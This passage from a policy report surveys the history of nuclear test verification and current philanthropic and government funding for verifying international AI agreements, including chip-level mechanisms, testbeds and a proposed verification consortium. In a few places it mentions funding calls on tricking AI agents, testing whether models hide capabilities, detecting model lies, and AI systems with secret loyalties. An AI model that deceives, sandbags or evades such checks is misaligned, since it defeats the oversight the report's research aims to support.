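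That plan changed after a dispute over who should own the programme. In 1972 Senator Clifford Case proposed moving it to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His supporters argued that the Pentagon had a conflict of interest, because it controlled research that could help end underground tests while arguing that they were militarily necessary. The agency itself opposed the move. Vela's $10 million budget was about as large as the agency's own, and the agency lacked the staff to manage the programme or the influence to protect the money. The Senate rejected the proposal by 45 votes to 33, but only after the Pentagon had promised to continue the research.

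Case's supporters had a point about ARPA's emphasis, even if the research was sound. ARPA widely publicized ways a country might hide a test but gave much less publicity to the limits of those methods. For example, a 20-kiloton explosion in deep, dry, loose sediment could look like one of 1 or 2 kilotons in hard rock. Considerable evidence suggested that the Soviet Union had no deposits deep enough to hide a test this way without leaving a crater, but officials rarely mentioned this evidence.

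### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't take effect until 1990. Before ratifying it, both countries had to agree on a verification system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This was difficult because, as Vela had shown, a large explosion in one kind of rock can produce the same reading on a distant seismograph as a smaller one in another, so an analyst in Nevada could not be sure of the size of a Soviet test.

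In 1987, senior specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They agreed on experiments that would let each side check the other's measuring methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own site while the other's scientists measured it there.

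The Americans favoured CORRTEX, in which technicians bury a cable near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushes it to measure the size of the explosion. The method depends much less on distant geology than a seismograph does, but inspectors have to be at the test site.

The US and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to design the experiment, and by April 1988 the US Air Force was loading equipment from the Nevada Test Site to ship to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Photographs in the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show airmen tying down 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX gear that July.

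The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August. Seven leading Soviet scientists watched from the control room, according to Discover's *testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever*. The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. That day the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), but the US government was not impartial, because it was promoting CORRTEX as its preferred method. Still, the comparison gave the two sides a basis for agreeing on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force two years later, according to the centre's *Lab-to-Lab*.

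The pace depended on access to the test sites. Both countries had conducted nuclear tests for decades and had specialists who could measure them, and much of the American equipment was already in Nevada. Officials negotiated for years before either side let the other in, but once they agreed to proceed, they completed both tests in about nine months. More research money in 1980 would probably have improved the instruments, but it couldn't have given the Americans access to Semipalatinsk.

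### Telling one missile from another

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, they used radiation detection equipment that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. The readings differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

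The equipment made it possible to answer one agreed question without the Soviet Union showing anyone the inside of a warhead. Neutron detectors were already familiar, and the treaty added the right to use one beside a Soviet missile. This again suggests that access mattered more than money or expertise, but the evidence is weaker than for the 1988 experiment because the article does not give the equipment's cost or development time.

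Help Net Security draws a pessimistic lesson for AI, arguing that inspectors can measure neutrons but can't tell from a model's code and internal numbers how it will behave in a conflict. This is a strong objection to treaties about the behaviour of military AI, but a weaker one to a rule such as "this data centre does no training", which power and network monitoring could help check. The article itself proposes starting with tracking computing power.

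### What the National Academies found

The United States now has permanent nuclear verification programmes, but they are not well organised. In 2019, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2020 to order the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the country's ability to monitor, detect and verify nuclear weapons activity. Their committee published an interim report in April 2021 and completed a classified final report in January 2023. The public summary, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), repeats the earlier findings and adds new ones.

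The committee had close ties to the agencies it reviewed. The Department of Energy paid for the study, and many members had worked at its laboratories. The first chair and vice-chair left midway and became the head of NNSA and the head of its nonproliferation office. The committee still concluded that the government gave the mission inconsistent and inadequate priority.

Responsibility is spread across several agencies, and a National Academies committee found that they consult one another largely informally. As a result, nobody produces a 10-to-20-year plan that could guide all the researchers. The committee wanted the White House to run a regular planning process with an outside advisory board, and to update the government's research strategy every four years.

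The Air Force and NNSA share responsibility for the system that now does the job of the Vela satellites, and their different priorities have caused problems. The Pentagon's inspector general described these problems in 2018, but the committee saw too little progress after that. The creation of the Space Force added another party to the arrangement. In the 1960s, ARPA acted as a broker between the Air Force and the nuclear laboratories on the same kind of project.

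The committee also found a gap between research and use. NNSA turns research into working tools for the IAEA, but the committee could not identify any organisation with the mandate, money and knowledge to do the same for the Air Force centre that monitors nuclear explosions. In arms control, the Pentagon would operate the tools that NNSA develops, but the two had no formal way of coordinating, partly because a Pentagon agency had shifted its own research elsewhere.

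Funding for new ideas was uneven too. NNSA often relied on the laboratories to support early work from their discretionary budgets before it committed its own money, which could leave gaps in important areas. Its university groups had five years of assured funding and had supported hundreds of students. But NNSA had set no benchmarks for judging whether the groups were meeting its needs, and the laboratories paid most of the cost of training the students who came to them.

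The committee praised the test facilities as good value, but recommended opening them to more academic, commercial and foreign partners. It also said NNSA should consider whether red teams would make the facilities more useful. The committee thought NNSA engaged too little with industry, and it described DARPA, which had started the field's first large programme, as underused.

The National Academies also recommended that NNSA continue its arms control research whatever the international climate, so that tools are ready when diplomats need them. Vela's budget had fallen by about 90% in the decade after 1963, although the satellites accounted for part of the drop. In the preface to its final report, the committee welcomed a recent increase in attention and funding for arms control work.

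### Who owns what the inspectors check

Governments owned the bombs, the missiles and the test sites in all of these cases. When ARPA needed to know what an explosion in a particular rock looked like from far away, the US government could set one off. Reagan and Gorbachev could order visits by scientists to each other's test sites. Private companies took part mostly as contractors. TRW built the Vela satellites to a government specification, and the government owned them.

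Companies own most of the hardware that runs frontier AI. A president who wanted to test a network tap in a leading AI data centre would need the owner's consent, a contract or a law. Besides the secrets that concern governments, the company would have its own to protect from inspectors and competitors. Even a friendly summit like the one that produced the 1988 experiment would only partly settle who gets access.

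AI verification researchers have an easier start in one respect. They can buy or rent advanced chips, as Lucid Computing has done for its testbed, whereas no university in 1959 could buy a warhead to practise on. Small teams can therefore build prototypes without waiting for a government. Testing those prototypes at full scale is harder, because researchers would need working data centres and would depend on their owners.

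AI training is also harder to detect remotely than a large nuclear test. A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of miles away, so Vela's researchers could study Soviet tests without Soviet permission. Outsiders may spot a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they cannot tell from a distance whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. On that question, AI inspectors would be more like the scientists at Semipalatinsk, who had to bring their instruments to the site.

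## What philanthropic funders have paid for

In the second half of 2024, three donors planned to give $4.1 million to projects on checking how people use AI chips. They were Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies; and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the recipients and sums, making it the clearest public record of philanthropic money for AI verification.

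### The flexHEG round

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or on an AI chip that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. The "flexible" kind, or flexHEG, is a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case. It could apply many rules to the chip while keeping the chip's work private. The fund describes the purpose as verification for "agreements regarding the development and use of advanced AI technology", so the round belongs in the narrow count.

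Four evaluators, called recommenders, judged the applications. For each applicant, recommenders estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The donors made similar estimates of how much they wanted to rely on each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and the donors could adjust the result. The method favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that all of them merely like. This helps unusual ideas, but the process does not ensure that the chosen projects fit together into a working system.

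The recommended grants, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
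| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila, a Quebec AI institute | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| *Total* | 2,699 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,099 |

All of Tallinn's money was for three companies, which together stood to receive 74% of the round. FLI's was all for universities and nonprofits. The final awards may differ from these figures, because the fund warned that it might add grants and that some might not happen if the donors found them too hard to finalise.

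Tallinn also paid for flexHEG work outside the round. The fund's Initiative Committee makes grants without waiting for applications. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled governors, or "FlexHEGs"* records a $500,000 grant from the committee to the company Saturn Data in 2024, funded by Tallinn. The wiki compiles grant records from other sources, so this is weaker evidence than the fund's own page. The grant brings the total to $4.6 million, about 70% of it from Tallinn.

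Verification is a small part of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for eleven rounds between 2019 and 2024, which add up to about $111 million. Only the flexHEG round was devoted to verification, and it makes up less than 4% of that money. General rounds can also include verification grants, so the total share could be higher.

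### Longview's call for hardware-enabled mechanisms

Longview Philanthropy advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until 6 June 2025, covered prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, red teams and workshops. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total. It was also exploring whether to seed a new organisation that would produce working flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) within two to three years. It put the initial grant at $2 million to $10 million, so that grant alone could have used all the money Longview expected to award.

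Longview required location checks to place a chip to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres and to work with leading Nvidia chips. It also asked for prototypes of "offline licensing", in which a chip slows down unless it holds a valid, signed licence. Its other priorities were devices that limit how fast data can leave a server, to stop thieves copying a model, and sensors that could tell training from inference by power draw or heat. It preferred designs that operators could add to existing chips.

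Longview hoped to stop cheats who would break the rules only if they expected to get away with it. It thought that ordinary companies that aren't looking for ways to break the rules need no special hardware, and that a hostile state that doesn't mind being caught will probably succeed in tampering. A mechanism can deter such cheats without being unbreakable, provided that inspections, cameras and diplomatic penalties back it up.

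The money can't go wholly into either count, because Longview gave three motives for the call: enforcing export controls, protecting AI models from theft, and verifying international agreements. A grant for verifying agreements would go in the narrow count, but one for a location check to enforce American export rules would go only in the broad count.

Longview has not listed the recipients on the call's page. In its account of 2025, it wrote that it had directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects and had "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, but it did not say how much of the money went to that field. The $2 million to $10 million is therefore only the announced range, and the sum awarded could lie outside it. Longview has been more open about a consortium on nuclear risk, of which it is a founding member. Carnegie Corporation of New York has published the projects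 that the consortium selected in its first round.

Longview Philanthropy's next call, *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, invited work on other subjects, such as AI systems with secret loyalties, AI-enabled mass surveillance and the misuse of autonomous weapons. It closed on 2 July 2026.

### Coefficient Giving and other funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures and more than twenty other donors. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered six subjects. None was named verification, but a verification project could have applied under "international AI governance" or "technical AI governance". Examples of the latter included compute governance (rules on who may use AI chips, and how) and ways to be transparent without revealing secrets.

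Coefficient Giving did not state a total for the call or list the applications it had funded. It said it usually prefers to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A grant at the top of that range would total $4 million, about as much as the whole flexHEG round, and could nearly double the known philanthropic money for verification.

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through a much larger call, its *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. The call listed 21 research areas, including ways to trick AI agents into behaving badly, methods for reading a model's internal workings, and tests of whether models hide what they can do. All 21 concern how AI systems behave rather than whether a company or government keeps an agreement, so neither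 count includes the $40 million.

The gap between $40 million and $4.1 million does not mean that these donors rejected verification, since they may have received few good proposals or thought that governments should pay. But philanthropists who worry about AI clearly have far more money than they have publicly committed to verifying agreements.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has funded work on lie detection, which could be confused with verification. With two partners, it asked for datasets of lies that language models produce, according to *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*. Selected teams would receive $10,000, up to $2,000 of computing time, and another $15,000 if their data met the specifications. This money is also outside both counts, because the competition tests whether a detector can recognise a model's false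 statement, not whether an operator's statement about a data centre is false, which is what a verifier wants to know.

FLI has organised work in the field as well as funding it. It initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people planned verification tools. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they mostly agreed on a minimum product built from add-on devices and a secure computing cluster. It does not give the cost of the event.

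The Survival and Flourishing Fund has continued with general rounds. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn is again the donor for 2026. The fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, and planned to announce the recommendations through the autumn. Individual grants may turn out to be for verification, but the estimate covers too much else to count as verification funding.

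| Round | Sum | Status | Purpose | Named recipients | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, flexHEG round, 2024 | $4.1 million | Recommended | Verifying AI agreements with chip hardware | Amodo, Earendil, TamperSec, universities, nonprofits | Narrow |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Initiative Committee, 2024 | $0.5 million | Awarded, according to Longterm Wiki | FlexHEG prototypes | Saturn Data | Narrow |
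| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety, 2025 | About $40 million | Announced | Behaviour and control of AI systems | None on the call's page | Neither |
| Longview Philanthropy, hardware-enabled mechanisms, 2025 | $2 million to $10 million | Announced | Export controls, model security, agreements | None on the call's page | Part narrow, part broad |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance, closed January 2026 | No total stated | Some grants made | Six governance subjects | None on the call's page | Depends on the grant |
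| Schmidt Sciences and partners, lie detection, 2026 | Up to $27,000 a team | Announced | Detecting false statements by AI models | None on the call's page | Neither |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all rounds, 2026 | $20 million to $40 million | Announced | Many causes | Due in autumn 2026 | Depends on the grant |

If Longview spent what it expected and every dollar went to agreements, the narrow count from these rounds would be $6.6 million to $14.6 million over two years. Only $4.6 million of that has named recipients.

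### Who pays the main research groups

Amodo's funding is the best documented because of the flexHEG round. Tallinn was to provide 89% of Amodo's $1.2 million grant. Amodo is now building a pilot system for recomputation, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also works on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

Grants like these make in-kind contributions harder to count. Amodo lent an H200 and current sensors to the power-monitoring study described earlier. If it bought them with Tallinn's money, a total that included both the grant and the equipment's value would count that money twice.

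Lucid Computing's backers are harder to trace. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. It does not give a budget or name who pays for Lucid's side of the work. Since Lucid is a startup, the money could come from investors, customers or grants.

RAND, a large American think tank, and MIRI both study verification alongside other subjects. The narrow count would include a gift to either only if the donor gave it for verification, so general support for MIRI would be left out even if MIRI spent some of it on a paper about network taps.

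The same few people and organisations appear repeatedly. MIRI's two leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders in Tallinn's 2025 round. Cankaya, whose working paper MIRI hosts, cites Amodo's first memory-wipe test. Some overlap is hard to avoid when few people understand the subject well enough to judge an application. But it leaves the field vulnerable if one donor changes their mind, and a weak idea that appeals to this circle may get little outside criticism.

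### What the public record leaves out

Some philanthropic money is never publicly disclosed. Longview advises donors privately as well as managing public funds, and Coefficient Giving may pass a strong application to any of its partner donors. A donor could then fund a verification laboratory without announcing it. Donors in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round are also free to make extra grants based on what they learned there. The true total is therefore probably higher than the public one, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

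Seven of the nine flexHEG grants were for general support of the recipient, and the other two were for general support of a named project. The round's purpose is clear, but a firm with other clients may spend unrestricted money on other work. The recipients' accounts would show how they spent it, but private companies rarely publish accounts in that much detail.

In 2025 the fund also introduced matching pledges, in which a donor promises to add, say, two dollars for every dollar a recipient raises elsewhere, up to a limit. A $1 million pledge could appear in a list of recommendations even if the recipient raised no money and the donor therefore paid none.

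None of these records shows when a recipient spent its grant. A laboratory that hired two engineers in the first month would have the same entry in a grant table as one still looking for them a year later.

### Philanthropists as owners

Philanthropists can move quickly. Longview aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within a month and to decide within three months of a full application. Coefficient Giving aimed to respond within three weeks at each application stage, before a longer investigation. By contrast, NNSA's 2026 budget became law almost four months into the fiscal year. A foundation is probably the better place to apply first for a new idea that needs $300,000 and a few chips.

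Philanthropic funders can also insist on openness. Longview strongly preferred applicants who would publish their code and hardware designs. Vela's staff, by contrast, struggled to get the Air Force's classified data. Openness is especially valuable for verification because each side has to trust the same device. Publishing a design also helps attackers, but a treaty device has to withstand an opponent who knows its design anyway.

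Independence from governments is a more doubtful advantage. A Chinese official may be less suspicious of a tap funded by a foundation than of one funded by the Pentagon. But Longview's call gave American export controls as one of its main reasons for the work and listed location checks first among its designs, so an official in Beijing could reasonably see the programme as an effort to keep chips out of China. Private funding makes research neutral only if the funder also chooses neutral purposes, such as the agreements that the flexHEG round was meant to support.

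Most grants are short, which is a serious weakness. Coefficient Giving's first grants last one or two years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides on funding one round at a time, while NNSA guarantees its university consortia five years of funding. A doctoral student who joined a flexHEG project in 2024 could not know whether a second round would follow. Coefficient Giving closed its governance call partly so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. That is a sensible use of a small team, but because of such changes researchers can't plan a decade of work around one foundation's priorities.

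Philanthropic funders can set requirements for verification mechanisms but cannot make chipmakers, AI companies or governments accept them. Longview specified accuracy, compatibility and price considerations in some detail, but acknowledged that major chipmakers might design and manufacture any mechanism that is deployed. It asked applicants to explain how their work would influence those companies. Amodo likewise needs governments and AI companies to say which claims they want verified. A foundation that guesses wrong about those claims may pay for a test that works well but checks something no treaty covers.

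Testing whether a system can withstand an attack by a state is the hardest gap to fill with private money. A foundation can hire skilled hackers, as Longview offered to do through dedicated teams and open competitions, but it cannot order an intelligence agency to attack a prototype with classified methods. Lucid's arrangement partly fills the gap. The host institute's red team will try to fake attestations, falsify power readings and physically tamper with the servers, and Lucid won't see its plans in advance. The team's findings will be public, which a classified team's could not be. But Lucid concedes that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster and that its system will not be "treaty-grade".

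Longview seems to have considered its own role temporary, at least for tamper resistance. Its call invited proposals for prototypes and for planning a larger effort on the subject, such as a DARPA programme.

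## Government programmes and proposals for a public owner

In its report on the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, IFP was still urging DARPA to start the kind of verification programme that Longview had in mind. Governments spend tens of millions of dollars and pounds on AI research programmes whose descriptions use words such as "verified", "assurance" and "trust", but almost none of that money belongs in the narrow count when the programmes are sorted by purpose.

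### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Congress gave it $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Secretary of Commerce has made it industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice. Those tasks do not include verifying compliance with agreements, so none of the $10 million has a stated purpose that would put it in the narrow count.

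CAISI also has to take developers' word that the models it tests are the ones in actual use. Developers supply the models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. An evaluator who distrusted the developer would want proof that the tested model is the one in use, and this is where Scher and Thiergart draw the line between evaluation and verification.

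One CAISI project is close to that border. In March, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A foreign inspector could use such a method to test a model without being able to copy it. CAISI's purpose is ordinary testing, so any money it spends on the project belongs in the broad count.

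CAISI's budget may grow. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know the right figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, also told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, since the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies. These figures cover all of CAISI's work, and it could use a larger budget to do many more evaluations without starting any verification research.

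### DARPA and the National Science Foundation

AI Forge looks like the federal programme best suited to supporting verification research. DARPA, CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, run it together. They offer university researchers access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which verification researchers badly want.

The subjects are different, though. DARPA took the three research areas from the president's AI Action Plan: interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within its operators' intentions) and robustness against attack. All three are meant to help US military or intelligence users decide whether they can rely on an AI system, not to check on a rival.

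One AI Forge challenge uses techniques familiar from verification. DARPA wants researchers to keep a record of an AI system from training to deployment, using signed files and reproducible training runs, so that a user can learn exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version. An arms inspector at a data centre would ask the same questions, but a state hiding a training run lacks the incentive to keep honest records that a supplier seeking a contract has. Grants for this challenge could be included in the broad count, while grants for the rest of AI Forge would be included in neither count.

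There may be little funding to classify so far. AI Forge was still asking universities in June 2026 to describe their capabilities by the 22nd, according to Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence*. DARPA updates its list of challenges every six months, so it could add verification without creating a new programme.

DARPA's other new programme in this area, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA's aim as developing AI components whose conclusions people can check by proof. Such proofs would verify an AI system's answers, but they would not help anyone check what a foreign data centre is doing.

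The NSF's VERITAS project ("VERified Infrastructure for Trustworthy AI in Science") has an even more misleading name. The NSF gave it $896,000 over three years, or about $300,000 a year. According to Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026), the team will document the models and datasets that scientists use, try out a new "AI Assurance Engineer" job at a supercomputing centre, and teach students to spot poisoned data. These are sensible ways to protect science from corrupted AI, but the grant belongs in neither count.

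The NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, a scheme for research organisations tackling problems that do not suit universities or companies. This is the agency's largest relevant sum, and it is not yet committed to particular subjects. IFP suggests using some of it for verification, which would not require a new vote in Congress. Even a 5% share would average $7.5 million a year.

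### The British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 employees and is one of the world's best-funded government efforts on dangerous AI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI reports more than £15 million in grant funding, in addition to its own research. It says in *Our Research Agenda* that its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways to reduce them.

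AISI's largest research scheme with outside groups is the Alignment Project. In February 2026 AISI announced a first group of 60 projects, all classed as alignment research. One of them might produce something a verifier could use, but the scheme is left out of both counts because its stated purpose is alignment.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's counterpart to DARPA, has three programmes that a casual reader might count.

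ARIA has a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, in which "verification" means formal proof. ARIA wants AI-written code, chip designs and control systems to come with mathematical guarantees that they work. The programme's 2026 call turned to cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams could apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build defences that AI helps to prove correct, and another team could apply for £2 million to £3 million to attack those defences. Proofs that take less work could also help to make network taps trustworthy, but ARIA is not funding that, so the programme falls outside the narrow count.

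*Scaling Trust* is about AI agents that need to deal with one another securely. ARIA plans to fund tools and basic research, and to run an open contest with prizes of several million pounds. Proving something to a stranger's agent without revealing the owner's secrets is a small version of the treaty problem, so some of this money could enter the broad count if the winning tools prove something about the underlying computing.

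The Scaling Inference Lab is a testbed funded with £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the business department. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, a few large, closed systems dominate the market, so the lab gives startups and research groups an open place to show new AI hardware in complete racks. The money is for chip innovation and belongs in neither count. It shows that the British government will pay for real AI hardware that outsiders may use, provided the case for it is commercial. A verification team could ask for time on those racks at little extra public cost.

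### Other governments

More public AI testing centres are opening elsewhere. New York State opened one at its Binghamton campus in November to test frontier systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). In Luxembourg, a public research institute tests models for bias, robustness and regulatory compliance, and the University of Luxembourg describes a new tool that will let other organisations set up similar test sites. The work in both places is evaluation, so neither count includes it.

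The funding figures here are American and European, so they don't show what Chinese ministries fund. The lack of a Chinese figure doesn't mean China spends nothing. Chinese researchers have written about verification, some with Western colleagues, and IFP lists China among the countries with a national AI institute.

### Who pays the red team at Lucid's testbed

The clearest case of a public body working on verification is the institute that hosts Lucid Computing's European testbed and supplies its red team. The institute also runs computer clusters for domestic users.

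Lucid has not named the institute, its country or the ministry behind it. It writes that a competent team will have been paid to break the system, but does not say who pays. The money may come from the institute's normal government budget or from Lucid. If Lucid is paying, the public contributes only the cluster and its staff's cooperation, and a government that supports the institute has not necessarily chosen to support verification.

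Outsiders should also trust the result less if the red team depends on the builder for its income, because the team then has a reason to be gentle. As a partial guard, Lucid has promised to publish the findings and has set targets that it could visibly miss. The system must estimate computing work from power readings with an error of no more than 10%, and detect both unauthorised movement of the chips and network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the red team finds.

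Lucid has a second site, in Sunnyvale, California, which it runs itself. The site is free for researchers who promise to publish, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, but it has one cabinet and AI chips are not guaranteed.

| Programme | Latest sum | What it pays for | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Testing AI models, best practice | Neither, apart from confidential testing methods (broad) |
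| AI Forge (DARPA, NSF, CAISI) | Still gathering information in June 2026 | Interpretability, control, robustness | Neither, apart from records of what is running (broad) |
| VERITAS (NSF) | $896,000 over three years | Protecting AI used in science | Neither |
| X-Labs (NSF) | $1.5 billion over ten years | Research organisations in many fields | Depends on the grant |
| AISI grants, including alignment | More than £15 million | Reducing risks from AI behaviour | Neither |
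| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | Proofs about AI-made code and designs | Neither |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | Prizes of several million pounds | Secure dealings between AI agents | Part broad at most |
| Scaling Inference Lab (ARIA and the business department) | £70 million | Testbed for new AI hardware | Neither |
| Red team at Lucid's European testbed | Undisclosed | Attacking verification tools | Narrow |

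Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that total spending to date on technical verification for international coordination is less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million to £10 million. He is asking for public money, so he has a reason to stress how little has been spent, but he also knows most of the projects. His figure is too low to include a large public programme in the narrow count, though a classified one could exist without his knowledge.

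### Money since the July letter

Three political events in 2026 might have led to verification funding: the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", the US-China dialogue agreed in September, and an accord that six technology companies signed with the president at the White House later that month. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

None of the three has a documented verification grant or contract behind it so far. The best evidence for this is indirect and inconclusive. IFP wrote its report after the dialogue was announced and still recommended almost everything a funded programme would contain, from grants to testbeds. Officials could have made commitments since then or in private.

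A letter in July had little chance of producing a new budget line by December, because stopgap funding laws like the current one normally stop agencies from starting new programmes. Agencies can move faster with money they already have, such as the X-Labs allocation.

The letter has affected proposals more than budgets. IFP built 23 recommendations around it, and Milton used it in August to argue that Britain should act first.

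### A consortium co-led by CAISI

IFP argues that no organisation has a mandate to ensure verification tools are ready if governments suddenly need them. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) that CAISI and industry would lead jointly, with philanthropists taking part.

AIVEC would start by deciding which properties of AI work its members want to verify, and by when. It would then plan the research, give grants and arrange for companies to donate hardware for testbeds. Later it would build a pilot data centre to show that the tools work together at an acceptable cost. It would also advise diplomats on what it would be realistic to verify under an agreement.

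IFP wants two kinds of prize. Small prizes would suit problems with a clear test of success, such as using power readings to tell training from inference when the operator is trying to disguise the difference. Another candidate is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator show mathematically that a given model produced a given output without revealing the model. These proofs are still far too slow for large AI systems. ZPrize, an earlier industry contest, paid out more than $4 million to speed them up for other uses and typically made them 2 to 11 times faster.

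The second kind is a contest between cheats and inspectors:

1. Companies and governments suggest rules that a future agreement might contain, such as "only inference is allowed".
2. Teams, which could include national AI institutes, propose verification systems. Judges choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a small cluster of AI chips, with less than a megawatt of power, and runs real work on it.
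4. The teams make mock agreements with one another and install their tools.
5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, and to teams that prove someone else broke one.

This would give developers a steady supply of people motivated to cheat, which they now lack. IFP concedes that no contest would match what a major intelligence service could do against a real treaty, and it also wants American intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre.

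A 2010 law would let CAISI hold such contests with donated prize money and a nonprofit organiser, so the consortium could start small without waiting for Congress. IFP considers a version of the consortium with no government role, but thinks only the US government can bring rival AI companies together and say which claims a treaty would need.

IFP also recommends that DARPA fund complete prototypes, following the precedent of Project Vela, and that the NSF fund the underlying science. It accepts that these efforts would overlap, because it thinks the matter is urgent enough to justify trying several approaches at once. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres, as they already do for nuclear material.

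IFP does not put a price on AIVEC, and the pilot data centre is also unpriced. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, but that would pay for all of CAISI's work. RAND has estimated that a trial version of a different facility, a data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign spies, would cost $37 million to $50 million. The two facilities would not be interchangeable, since devices that let outsiders check a data centre may also give attackers a way in. Still, the estimate suggests that a pilot would cost more than Milton thinks the whole field has spent.

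AIVEC's design creates a conflict of interest, because AI companies would help choose the claims it works on and its tools would later check those same companies. A company might favour tools that are cheap to install over tools that catch more cheating. In 1972, Senator Case's supporters made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's control of Vela. CAISI is not an obvious counterweight, because it currently serves as industry's contact in government. As a simple safeguard, companies could advise on what is practical while public officials decide what counts as adequate detection.

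### A three-year hardware programme

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a much narrower programme of about $30 million over three years for one technology, the kind of secure processor that the 2024 flexHEG round supported. The processor's case would erase its secret keys if anyone broke in. The processor would sit in the path of the AI chip's data, so it could be used to check claims about the chip's work without anyone having to trust the rest of the machine.

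The programme could be a DARPA-style competition between several teams with different designs, or a focused research organisation, which is a temporary nonprofit with a single technical goal and one full-time team. Ammann and Dalrymple reject scattered academic grants, which they expect to be slow and too far from the hardware that companies use. They would end the programme with a prototype that works in realistic conditions and leave production to industry.

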